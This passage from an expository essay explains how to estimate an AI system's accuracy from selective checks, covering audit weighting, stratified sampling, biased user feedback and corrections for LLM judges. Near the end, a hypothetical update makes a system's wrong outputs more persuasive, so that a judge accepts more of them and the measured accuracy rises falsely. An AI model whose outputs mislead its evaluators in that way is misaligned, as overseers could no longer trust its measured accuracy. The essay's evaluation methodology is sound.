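| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

When the model was trained mainly on high-risk returns, its population estimate was off by 16.4% on average, even though it had 500 pieces of information about each return, including every figure the taxpayer reported. All the methods used random audits for the first two years. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias by more than half and cost about 5% of the revenue. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost removed the bias for a similar loss of revenue, but its estimates varied much more.

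That variation is a serious drawback with only 600 audits a year. The typical total error, calculated as the square root of bias squared plus spread squared, is about 31% for the highest-recovery setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for the highest predictions alone, and 10% for the highest predictions with a random tenth. So the biased estimates would typically have been closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider them unacceptable for many public uses because they come with no guarantee. The spread of an unbiased estimate shrinks as audits accumulate, and auditors can roughly estimate it from the sample itself. The researchers could measure the bias here only because they had audits of the entire simulated population.

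### Removed posts and sampled views

Facebook and YouTube also publish the number of posts or videos they removed for breaking their rules. They also publish an estimate, based on a random sample of views, of the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure bias, because one is a count of items and the other is a share of views.

A count of selected records and an estimate from a random sample can even move in opposite directions. Suppose users upload 10,000 posts a month that break a platform's rules, and the platform improves its detection so that it removes 8,000 of them instead of 5,000. Removals rise by 60%, which could look like a worsening problem, while the number of rule-breaking posts left up falls from 5,000 to 2,000. A random sample of views would show the improvement, provided reviewers judge the sampled posts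 correctly. The share of flagged posts that break the rules wouldn't measure it, because users and software flag posts that already look suspicious.

### Patients who happened to be tested

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each patient's exact risk of a condition. The model was right for 75% of all patients, and its errors were due to chance. The researchers then kept the model the same and varied who got tested. Accuracy among tested patients was 63% when those with a risk near 50% were the most likely to be tested, and 85% when clear-cut cases were.

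Which measures stayed accurate depended on how patients were selected for testing. In both of those simulations, the model's probabilities stayed well calibrated among tested patients, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% had the condition. When testing instead depended directly on whether a patient had the condition, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, but sensitivity and specificity stayed correct. Even if one measure looks right, an evaluator therefore can't assume that a selected record is sound.

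Corbin and colleagues also used real results from Stanford's hospitals and clinics for three common laboratory tests. They trained models to predict whether a result would be abnormal, then simulated an alert for doctors to skip the test when the model was confident. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with an abnormal result above a random patient with a normal one (0.5 is no better than guessing). AUROC was up to 20% lower among the tests that remained than among all of them. The model was as good as before, but the alert had removed its easiest cases from the record, so a hospital could have wrongly concluded that the model was failing.

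Their remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random, 5% in one set of simulations, so that doctors still order some of the tests the model classifies as unnecessary. This works like the spot checks that Gibbs and colleagues apply to confident AI decisions. The Stanford comparison is a simulation that assumes doctors obey every alert. Even its complete record contains only tests that doctors had chosen to order, so we can't use it to measure how the models would perform on other patients.

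The electrocardiogram study by Schubert and colleagues also evaluates models on untested patients. Its main hospital dataset contains 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterization and 65,854 with neither catheterization nor a stress test. The three models trained on this hospital's catheterized patients had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones. The researchers also trained models on several diagnoses using data from a hospital in Chongqing and applied them to the same two groups.

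| What the model learned to predict | AUROC, catheterized | AUROC, untested |
|---|---|---|
| Artery reopened or bypassed (best of three models) | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Sudden blockage of a heart artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

Acute coronary syndrome is a broad diagnosis that covers heart attacks and unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that may not show up on an electrocardiogram. Anyone choosing among these four models by their results on catheterized patients would pick the first, even though it ranks untested patients slightly worse than chance. The blockage model is mediocre on catheterized patients but does best on untested ones. Among untested patients, the rate of serious cardiac events rises from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest blockage scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. When the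 angina model scores these patients, the rate falls from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

The two columns use different outcomes (a procedure within 10 days in the first, a serious cardiac event within 30 days in the second), which may explain some of these differences. The first model also has an advantage in the first column because it was trained to predict that outcome. A change of outcome could easily weaken a model's ranking, but it is a less plausible explanation for a reversed ranking.

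Sometimes nobody can compare selected records with random ones, because some of the outcomes can't be known. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited or withdrawn life support or another fatal complication had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances. Models that ranked the other 1,068 patients about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the 1,429. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as opinions, so disagreeing with them doesn't show that a model is wrong.

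### Applying this to AI research outputs

In the tax and medical cases, whoever decided what to check had information related to the answer. How they used it determined the direction of the gap between selected and random records. IRS officials selected returns that were likely to contain errors, so audited returns looked worse than the rest. The laboratory alert screened out easy cases, so the model looked worse than it was. Doctors sent patients for catheterization partly because of symptoms that the electrocardiogram models couldn't use, and models trained on those patients looked much better than they were.

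A record of AI research outputs overstates the system's accuracy if the outputs that are easy to check are also the more accurate ones. This is plausible for mathematics and code, where developers can train a model against automatic checks, but none of the studies above compares a language model's accuracy on easily checked outputs with its accuracy on a random audit of all its outputs. Choi and colleagues did audit a language model at random, but on multiple-choice answers that were all equally easy to mark. The 722 OpenAI manuscripts would allow the comparison if referees checked a random sample of them, including those without a Lean version.

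Until somebody does this, borrowing a figure from tax or medicine would be a mistake. A record's bias depends on the unchecked share and the accuracy gap, and both vary with who does the checking and why. The IRS's face-to-face audits covered less than 0.5% of returns, whereas the owner in the running example checks 70% of outputs. The units also differ. A fall in AUROC from 0.770 to 0.478 does not mean that 29% more of the predictions are wrong, and a recovery 3.4 times as large does not measure how many proofs contain errors.

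A measured gap can still be useful within the same program. Erard suggested comparing operational and random audit estimates in a year that has both, then using the difference to correct operational estimates in later years. In the running example, a large random audit would show that the record of quick checks is 7.5 points too high, and the owner could subtract 7.5 points from the next quarter's record. This correction becomes inaccurate if the gap changes, and the owner would need another random audit to notice. If an update reduced accuracy on slow outputs from 70% to 50% and left the quick ones unchanged, the record would stay at 95% and the corrected figure at 87.5%, while true accuracy would fall to 81.5%.

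## Weighting audited outputs by their chance of selection

An auditor with a fixed number of audits often has good reasons to audit some kinds of output at a higher rate than others. In the running example, slow outputs are wrong six times as often as quick ones (30% against 5%), so auditing a slow output is more likely to find an error that the owner can fix. Some errors also do more damage than others. And an equal-chance draw may include too few outputs from a small group to estimate that group's accuracy.

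Errors can also be concentrated where a reviewer would not think to look. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, a language model labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. It missed 55% of the remote jobs, which were scattered through the much larger unflagged group. A reviewer who checked only the flagged postings would have seen none of these errors and would have found the label very precise, because the model wrongly flagged less than 1% of the postings that were not remote. The audit therefore sampled both groups, drawing more heavily from the parts of the unflagged group where remote jobs were most likely.

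Uneven sampling makes a plain average of the results wrong. If the auditor draws 10% of the quick outputs and 30% of the slow ones, there are 70 + 90 = 160 audits. On average, 66.5 of the quick outputs and 63 of the slow ones are right, so the plain average is 129.5 / 160, or 80.9%. This is 6.6 points below the true accuracy of 87.5%, because slow outputs make up 30% of the population but 56% of the audits.

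### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. Write N for the number of outputs in the population and πᵢ for the inclusion probability of output i, and let Rᵢ be 1 if that output is right and 0 otherwise. The estimate of accuracy is

(1/N) × the sum of Rᵢ / πᵢ over the audited outputs.

An audited quick output has an inclusion probability of 0.1, so it counts as ten outputs. An audited slow output has an inclusion probability of 0.3, so it counts as three and a third. With these weights, the 66.5 correct quick outputs become 665 and the 63 correct slow ones become 210. The total is 875 correct outputs out of 1,000, an estimated accuracy of 87.5%.

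The proof that this works on average takes a few lines. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the auditor draws output i and 0 otherwise, so that the average of Aᵢ over all possible draws is πᵢ. The sum over audited outputs is the same as the sum of Aᵢ × Rᵢ / πᵢ over all N outputs. Only Aᵢ varies from draw to draw, so the expected value of the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ πᵢ × Rᵢ / πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ,

which is the true accuracy. The proof doesn't require R to be 0 or 1. If Rᵢ is the cost of the error in output i, in dollars, the same formula estimates the average cost of errors.

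*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which uses this estimator to test language models on a smaller version of a large benchmark, points out that the average is taken over possible samples while the predictions stay fixed. If drawing a different sample would change the model's input and therefore its predictions, the proof no longer applies. An auditor can avoid this problem by freezing the outputs before drawing the sample.

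The proof also divides by πᵢ, so every inclusion probability must be greater than zero, a condition called positivity. An output with no chance of selection never enters the sum, and reweighting the other outputs cannot make up for its absence. If the auditor draws only quick outputs, the estimate averages 665 / 1,000, or 66.5%, as if all 300 slow outputs were wrong. The auditor can then only bound what the missing outputs might contribute.

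### The Hájek version

A second estimator, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

(the sum of Rᵢ / πᵢ over the audited outputs) ÷ (the sum of 1 / πᵢ over the audited outputs).

With exactly 70 quick and 90 slow audits, the weights add up to 700 + 300 = 1,000, and the two estimators give the same result. They differ when the number of audits is random, such as when outputs go into use one at a time and the auditor decides at random, separately for each one, whether to audit it. The number of quick outputs audited then varies around 70 with a standard deviation of about 8.

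Suppose the auditor happens to draw 78 quick outputs and 90 slow ones, and the two groups are 95% and 70% right as usual. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of accuracy is (741 + 210) / 1,000, or 95.1%. The same formula applied to the wrong outputs gives an error rate of 12.9%, so the two rates add up to 108%. The Hájek version divides by the sum of the sampled outputs' weights, 1,080, instead of 1,000 and gives 88.1% right and 11.9% wrong.

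With separate draws, the standard error in the running example is about 8.0 points for Horvitz–Thompson and 2.2 points for Hájek. Fixing the numbers of quick and slow audits in advance lowers it to 2.1 points for both. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) makes the general point that estimates vary less when the sample size is fixed than when each item is drawn independently.

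Hájek's estimator is slightly biased in small samples, because the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. The bias shrinks as audits accumulate, and the gain in precision usually outweighs it. A more serious drawback is that the estimate can look plausible even when positivity fails. If the auditor draws only quick outputs, the formula gives 665 / 700, or 95%, the same misleading figure the owner started with.

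### Dividing the audits between groups

Fixing the number of audits in each group is called stratified sampling, and the groups are strata. The auditor draws at random within each stratum and then averages the strata's accuracies in proportion to their size. If stratum h contains N_h outputs, makes up a share W_h of the population and receives n_h audits, the variance of the estimate is

Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × S_h² / n_h,

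where S_h² measures how much the results vary within the stratum. For right-or-wrong marks it is approximately p(1 − p), where p is the stratum's accuracy.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the audits equal to its share of the population. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the number of audits proportional to N_h × S_h, so a stratum gets more audits if it is larger or its results vary more. This minimises the variance of the estimate for a given number of audits. In the running example, S is about 0.22 for quick outputs and 0.46 for slow ones. Multiplying these by the stratum sizes, 700 and 300, gives roughly 153 and 137, so 160 audits divide into 84 quick outputs and 76 slow ones.

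| How the auditor divides 160 audits | Quick | Slow | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw, no strata | about 112 | about 48 | 2.40 |
| Proportional | 112 | 48 | 2.25 |
| 10% of quick, 30% of slow | 70 | 90 | 2.11 |
| Neyman | 84 | 76 | 2.07 |
| Nearly all on slow outputs | 10 | 150 | 4.86 |

All the sensible choices have similar standard errors, and the best possible division's is only about a seventh lower than a plain random draw's. The last row's is much higher, because each of the ten quick audits represents 70 outputs, so one extra error among them lowers the estimated accuracy by 7 points. That division might still appeal to an auditor who wants to catch as many errors as possible, since they would find about 45, compared with about 20 in a plain draw.

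For measuring overall accuracy, a stratum deserves more audits because its results vary, which isn't quite the same as being inaccurate. If an auditor knew that every output in a stratum was wrong, auditing more of them would add nothing to the estimate. (These figures also treat all audits as equally expensive, although slow outputs take longer to check.)

Neyman allocation depends on the accuracy of each stratum, which the auditor does not know yet. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage version that marks ten outputs per stratum first and uses the results to allocate the rest. Simply pooling the two stages would tend to overstate the accuracy of a mostly accurate system. If the first ten outputs in a stratum all happen to be right, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further audits, so those ten still heavily influence its estimated accuracy. If several happen to be wrong, the stratum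 gets many more audits, which dilute the effect of the first ten. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by giving each of the first ten outputs a weight of one and weighting the second-stage sample to represent the rest of the stratum.

Proportional allocation gives the tightest guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about how results vary. With 160 audits and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the margin of error is 10.7 points under proportional allocation and 12.1 points when the audits are split 70 and 90.

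### Very small inclusion probabilities

If the auditor draws each output independently, a correct output with inclusion probability π adds (1 − π) / π to the variance of the estimated number of correct outputs. This is 9 when π is 10%, 99 when it is 1%, and 999 when it is 0.1%. In the audit of job postings, one audited record in the largest unflagged stratum could represent 300 records, and that stratum accounted for most of the audit's uncertainty.

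Small selection probabilities are most dangerous when the auditor assigns them to outputs that look safe but include errors. Suppose a system labels 800 of its 1,000 outputs certain and 200 doubtful, 125 of the 1,000 are wrong, and the auditor randomly draws 16 of the certain outputs and 100 of the doubtful ones. If all the errors are among the doubtful outputs, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a plain random audit of 116 outputs. If all the errors are among the certain outputs, it is 7.2 points. The estimate is still unbiased, but about 6% of such audits would find no errors. The auditor would then estimate accuracy at 100%, and the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero.

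*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which audits language models that label online comments, proves that a model's scores can't bias the estimate, even if they are computed from the right answers and designed to mislead. Such scores can only increase the number of labels the auditor needs to reach the same precision. The result requires every sampling probability to be positive and to depend only on labels the auditor has already collected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice. Drift in the score that guides the sampling can widen the confidence intervals, but reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased.

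In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a model's benchmark score from a small number of marked answers, using a weaker model to predict which questions would be informative. An existing method, which gave each question its own selection probability and weighted the answers by the inverse of that probability, did not beat plain random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Based on the weaker model's predictions, it had given low probabilities to some questions that were hard for the tested model. The few of these that were drawn had weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

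They replaced the individual probabilities with five strata, based on how much the weaker model's answers to a question varied over ten attempts. They then approximated Neyman allocation, but added a constant of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated variability, which kept the design fairly close to proportional allocation. Since the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong mark is at most 0.5, no stratum could be sampled more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another, apart from rounding. With 70 marks, the design improved modestly on plain random sampling, cutting the mean squared error by up to 28% and the typical error by up to about 15%.

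### Strata based on a model's confidence

The main reason to sort outputs by a model's stated confidence is that outputs with higher confidence are often more accurate, even when the stated figures are far too high. In their simulated audits of GPT-5.5, Choi and colleagues split the confidence scale into five bands and merged neighbouring bands until each contained at least 25 answers. They compared the proportional allocation described earlier with two other ways of dividing 200 marks.

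| Allocation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each band | 4.56 |
| In proportion to the band's size | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true variability | 2.41 |

All three had almost no bias, but the equal split was much less precise because most answers were in one or two large bands, which got no more marks than the sparse ones. By the usual formula, a plain random audit of about 75 answers would have been as precise as this stratified audit of 200. An equal split does almost as well as Neyman allocation in the running example, where both groups are large. There, 80 quick and 80 slow audits would give a standard error of 2.08 points.

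The fall from 4.56 to 2.46 points is therefore due to correcting a poor allocation, not to the confidence scores. Using the scores lowers the figure from the roughly 2.8 points expected from 200 answers drawn without strata to 2.46, which is equivalent to marking about 50 more answers. Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge improves on proportional allocation by only 0.05 points, so a pilot to approximate it would have helped little here.

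### Checking every flagged case and a sample of the rest

An algorithm that searches patient records for a rare condition flags few of the patients. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing the charts of all flagged patients and a random sample of the others. Each flagged patient has an inclusion probability of 1 and therefore a weight of 1. If reviewers read m of the N₋ unflagged charts, each of those m charts gets a weight of N₋ / m.

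The researchers tested the design on an algorithm that detects whether breast cancer has returned, using a cohort of 3,336 patients at Duke University's health system. Reviewers had read every chart, so the researchers could treat most of the unflagged charts as unread and compare the resulting estimates with the full results. They repeated the sampling 500 times.

The analysis of recurrence within three years included the 2,503 patients with enough follow-up. The published rates imply that the algorithm flagged 136 of them, half correctly, and missed 40 recurrences among the other 2,367. The simulated audits covered all 136 flagged charts and 125 unflagged ones, so each audited unflagged chart represented about 19 unflagged patients. The table's plain counts are calculated from these numbers, and its weighted estimates are averages over the simulated audits.

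| Measure | True value | Plain count of charts read | Weighted estimate | Typical error of weighted estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63.0% | about 97% | 65.5% | 13.6 |
| Specificity | 97.2% | about 64% | 97.2% | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | about 73% | 95.7% | 0.9 |

The algorithm misses more than a third of recurrences, but the plain count makes it look as if it catches nearly all of them. The plain count also understates the algorithm's accuracy by more than 20 points. Tang and colleagues found errors of similar size in 162 simulated scenarios. On average, the plain count overstated sensitivity by 12.9 points and understated specificity by 38.1 points and accuracy by 21.6 points.

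Weighting removes most of the bias, but the sensitivity estimate remains imprecise. A sample of 125 unflagged charts contains only about two missed recurrences on average, and finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated number of missed patients by 19. That has little effect on accuracy, which is calculated over 2,503 patients, but a large effect on sensitivity, which is calculated over 108. An audit large enough to estimate accuracy can therefore be far too small to estimate sensitivity. The sensitivity estimate also keeps a small upward bias because its denominator is itself estimated.

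Tang and colleagues also tried to improve the sampling of unflagged patients. They read 75 charts first, then switched to Neyman allocation across five risk groups if the results suggested it would help enough. This did not consistently reduce the error. The typical error in sensitivity was 13.7 points instead of 13.6 for recurrence within three years, 10.8 instead of 11.1 within four years, and 8.2 instead of 8.0 within five. Even with perfect knowledge of the risk groups, plain random sampling would have had only 1.08 to 1.24 times the variance of Neyman allocation.

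The design covers only patients whose outcome can be determined from a chart. The three-year analysis excluded patients with no recorded recurrence and less than three years of follow-up, which is one reason it omits 833 of the 3,336 patients. An equivalent audit of an AI system would exclude unresolved outputs from the population, and its accuracy claim would then have to exclude them too.

### Probabilities estimated afterwards

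In all of these designs, the auditor knows the inclusion probabilities because they set them before the draw. Many track records, however, come from unplanned checks. An analyst can still estimate how likely each kind of output was to be checked and use these estimates in the same weighting formula, but the justification is much weaker.

The estimated weights work only if, among outputs that look the same in the records, whether an output was checked is unrelated to whether it is correct. Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, state a condition of this kind and note that auditors can guarantee it for any sample they draw themselves. If they inherit a selective sample, the condition may hold only if they have recorded the right background characteristics. In the tax example, the missing characteristic was the receipts, which officials saw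 and the analyst did not.

Suppose users of the system in the running example voluntarily check 420 of the quick outputs (60%) and 30 of the slow ones (10%). They find 399 and 21 of these right, so the recorded accuracy is (399 + 21) / 450, or 93.3%. If the owner has noted which outputs are quick to check, the rates of 60% and 10% are easy to estimate. Weighting by them gives 399 / 0.6 + 21 / 0.1 = 665 + 210 = 875 right outputs out of 1,000, which is the correct accuracy of 87.5%.

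Now suppose the owner has recorded only the topic of each output.

| Topic | Quick | Slow | Checked by users | Right among checked | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 300 | 200 | 200 | 185 (92.5%) | 85% |
| Other | 400 | 100 | 250 | 235 (94.0%) | 90% |

The estimated chance of a check is 40% for mathematics and 50% for other topics. Weighting by these rates gives an estimate of 462.5 + 470 = 932.5 correct outputs, or 93.25%. This removes less than a tenth of a point from a bias of nearly six points. Most of the bias remains because, within each topic, users checked the easy outputs more often and those outputs were more accurate, which the owner could not discover from the records.

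Records rarely show how easy an output is to check. An owner could log related features, such as an output's length or whether it came with tests, and weights based on them would probably help. But some outputs without tests are still easier to check than others, and users will tend to check those.

A second problem with voluntary checks is that users' decisions to rate an output may depend on whether it is right. Suppose that 875 of 1,000 outputs are right, that 40% of users who get a wrong output press thumbs-down, and that 4% of those who get a right one press thumbs-up. The owner sees 50 thumbs-down, 35 thumbs-up and 915 outputs without a rating, so the recorded accuracy is 35 / 85, or 41%. The counts would be the same if only half the outputs were right, with 7% of users who got a right output and 10% of those who got a wrong one responding. The owner can't tell from these counts whether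 the accuracy is 87.5% or 50%, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested ways to estimate the quality of a system's answers when users choose which ones to rate. The study used a public dataset of roughly 64,000 prompts, treated GPT-4's ratings of the answers as the ground truth, and simulated users who were more likely to respond to some topics and to bad answers. The plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 points. Statistical models that grouped the answers by topic but had little information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond were still off by 22 to 33 points. A model with rough prior information about those response rates was off by 4 to 13 points.

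Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can get this prior information from the feedback channel without any ground truth. In the thumbs example, though, the channel shows 50 thumbs-down and 35 thumbs-up, and to turn these counts into response rates the operator needs to know how many users were satisfied, which is the figure the operator is trying to estimate. Prior information from another source could help, but the result would be only as good as that source. They also cite a deployed system with a recorded quality of 34% and a "recovered" quality of 83%. That case comes from their own earlier filing on the method, and the higher figure appears to be a corrected estimate, so it is weak evidence that the correction works.

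Estimates can be biased even when the chance of selection depends only slightly on the outcome. In a stress test by Tang and colleagues, patients with the disease had 1.2 times the odds of having their chart read in the second stage, compared with patients in the same risk group without it. This biased the estimates of sensitivity, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they did without this dependence.

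The owner can still use the ratings by treating rated outputs as Tang and colleagues treat flagged patients. Each of the 85 rated outputs counts once, and experts audit a random 100 of the 915 unrated ones. On average they find 91.8 right, which scales up to 840 of the 915. Adding the 35 rated outputs that were right gives 875 out of 1,000, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The estimate doesn't depend on why some users responded and others didn't, because the random draw gives every unrated output a known chance of selection. If users sometimes rate outputs incorrectly, experts also have to check the 85 rated outputs.

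## Combining a few expensive audits with many cheap machine judgments

User ratings cost the owner nothing, but in the last example they covered only 85 of the 1,000 outputs. Another model, used as a judge, can mark all 1,000, including the 300 that take experts a long time to check. The judge makes mistakes, and collecting more of its marks doesn't remove them. A random audit can measure those mistakes, and evaluators have two main ways to use the result.

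### The difference estimator

Suppose the owner can choose between two judges. Both accept 95% of correct outputs, a sensitivity of 0.95. The lenient judge also accepts 40% of wrong outputs, while the strict one accepts 10%, so their false-positive rates are 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 44 of 875 | 44 of 875 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 of 125 | 12 or 13 of 125 |
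| Share of all outputs accepted | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| Agreement with the truth | 91% | 94% |

An owner who reported the share of outputs accepted as the system's accuracy would get closer to the true 87.5% with the lenient judge, but only because that judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happen to nearly cancel at this level of accuracy. If the system were right only half the time, the same judge would accept 67.5% of its outputs.

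Write Jᵢ for the judge's mark on output i (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) and Rᵢ for the truth, as before. Experts audit n outputs drawn at random from the N on the list. The difference estimator is

(the average of Jᵢ over all N outputs) + (the average of Rᵢ − Jᵢ over the n audited outputs).

Suppose the strict judge accepts 84.4% of all outputs. Experts audit 100 of them and find 90 right, while the judge had accepted 86 of the same 100. Adding this 4-point difference to the judge's overall rate gives an estimate of 88.4%. This is lower than the 90% from the audit alone because the judge accepted a slightly larger share of the audited outputs than of all outputs, which suggests that the audited ones were a little easier.

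A random draw gives every output the same chance of an audit, so the expected average of R − J in the sample equals its average over the whole list. Adding the average of J leaves the average of R, which is the true accuracy. J cancels whatever its values are, so the estimate is unbiased even with a terrible judge. A judge that is always wrong accepts 12.5% of the outputs, the average difference is 75 points, and the two add up to 87.5%. But that judge doubles the standard error, so the owner would need four times as many audits for the same precision. (If some outputs have a higher inclusion probability than others, the auditor weights each difference by one divided by that probability.)

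Survey statisticians used this estimator long before language models existed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals that require no assumptions about the model making the predictions.

When every output is judged, the variance of the estimate is the variance of R − J divided by n. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of R − J, which comes to 0.094 for the lenient judge and 0.055 for the strict one. The variance of R alone is 0.109, so each audit is worth 1.17 plain audits when combined with the lenient judge's marks and 1.98 when combined with the strict judge's. With 100 audits, using the strict judge narrows the usual margin of error from 6.5 points to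 4.6.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

The estimate of the system's accuracy is (the average of Rᵢ over the audited outputs) + λ × (the average of Jᵢ over all outputs − the average of Jᵢ over the audited ones), where Rᵢ is the audit result for output i, Jᵢ is the machine judgment of the same output, and λ is the weight given to the machine judgments.

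Setting the weight λ to 0 gives the plain audit, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. The method chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) describes the result as essentially never worse than either of these two estimators. For the two judges, the best weights are about 0.57 and 0.71, and each audit then gives as much precision as 1.46 and 2.50 plain audits, respectively.

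The auditor has to estimate λ from the audited outputs, which is unreliable when there are few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Mani and others that, for normally distributed data and n audits, PPI++ beats the plain audit only if the correlation between judgment and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That is about 0.10 for 100 audits and 0.35 for ten. The lenient judge's correlation of 0.56 exceeds both, but these thresholds are only a rough guide because right-or-wrong marks aren't normally distributed.

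The guarantee also depends on two conditions that the owner could easily violate. First, the audit must be random. Suppose a judge grades every quick output correctly but accepts every slow one, so that it accepts 96.5% of the list. If experts audit only quick outputs, they find no mistakes to correct, and the "corrected" accuracy stays at 96.5%, even further from the truth than the original 95% track record. A random audit would show that the judge overstates accuracy by 9 points on average.

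Second, the owner must not tune the judge on the same audited outputs used to measure its differences from the experts, a practice Song and colleagues call double-dipping. If the owner rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the experts on all 100, the average difference is zero and the estimate equals the judge's acceptance rate, with no correction for any mistakes on the other 900. An owner with few labels can split the audited outputs into parts, tune on all but one, measure the differences on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

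### Correcting the acceptance rate

The second method works backwards from the share of outputs that the judge accepts. If the system's accuracy is θ, a judge with sensitivity s and false-positive rate α accepts a share

q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the lenient judge, it gives (0.88125 − 0.4) / 0.55 = 0.875, which is the true accuracy.

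To estimate s and α, experts have to mark some of the outputs the judge has marked. The false-positive rate, α, is harder to estimate because only wrong outputs can be used, and 100 random audits contain only 12 or 13 of them. If the experts' sample puts the lenient judge's rate at 0.5 instead of 0.4, the estimated accuracy falls to 84.7%. Dividing by s − α, which Choi and colleagues call the discrimination gap, also magnifies every sampling error. If the gap is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong outputs equally often and the formula has no solution.

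To compare this method with a plain random audit, Choi and colleagues divide the number of human labels a plain audit needs by the number the judge needs for the same precision. With unlimited free judgments, this label-efficiency ratio is

η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]².

Above 1, the judge saves labels. The table compares η with the corresponding figures for the difference estimator.

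| Plain audits that one expert label is worth | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by error rates (η) | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Difference estimator | 1.17 | 1.98 |
| Difference estimator with the best λ | 1.46 | 2.50 |

The judges agree with the truth at similar rates, 91% and 94%. But when the owner corrects the acceptance rate, an expert label is worth almost three times as much with the strict judge as with the lenient one, and using the lenient judge is worse than using none. When most outputs are right, a judge can reach high agreement by accepting nearly everything, which does little to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

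The first row is also optimistic because it assumes that experts can divide their labels between right and wrong outputs in the best proportion. For the lenient judge, that means about 24 wrong outputs in every 100. Since nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, the experts would have to mark nearly 200 to find that many. With an ordinary random sample, the ratios are 0.46 and 1.50. Chen and colleagues report a proof that the difference estimator has the smaller variance of the two methods in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations.

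### How often real judges save labels

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, the set of exam questions used in their audits of GPT-5.5. This produced 413,562 usable judgments across 56 pairs of judge and judged model. η was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions involve images.

GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest ratio, 1.45, with 89% of its judgments correct. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its judgments were correct but the ratio was 0.25, so correcting its acceptance rate would take four times as many human labels as a plain audit. After the judge's fees, the best pair saves money only if a human label costs more than about 9 cents, and the least favourable of the six only if it costs more than $21.55. Expert review of a proof would easily cost more than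 that, but these judges were marking multiple-choice answers, and their error rates on proofs may be quite different.

These results are good evidence against correcting acceptance rates but weaker evidence against judges in general, because η does not apply to the difference estimator. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.402, and it judged 70% of answers correctly. Those figures imply that about 41% of the answers were right. By the formulas above, η is then about 0.25, while a label is worth 0.90 plain audits with the difference estimator and 1.24 under PPI++ with the best λ. Correcting this judge's acceptance rate would therefore take about four times as many labels as a plain audit, but PPI++ could use the same judge to save roughly a fifth of the labels.

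### Reusing a judge's error rates

One advantage of error rates is that the owner might measure them once and reuse them for several systems. This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on each system's outputs. Suppose an update leaves the example system's accuracy at 87.5% but makes its wrong outputs more persuasive, so the lenient judge now accepts 60% of them instead of 40%. The judge then accepts 90.6% of all outputs. Correcting that figure with the old 40% rate gives an estimated accuracy of 92.0%, a false improvement of 4.5 points.

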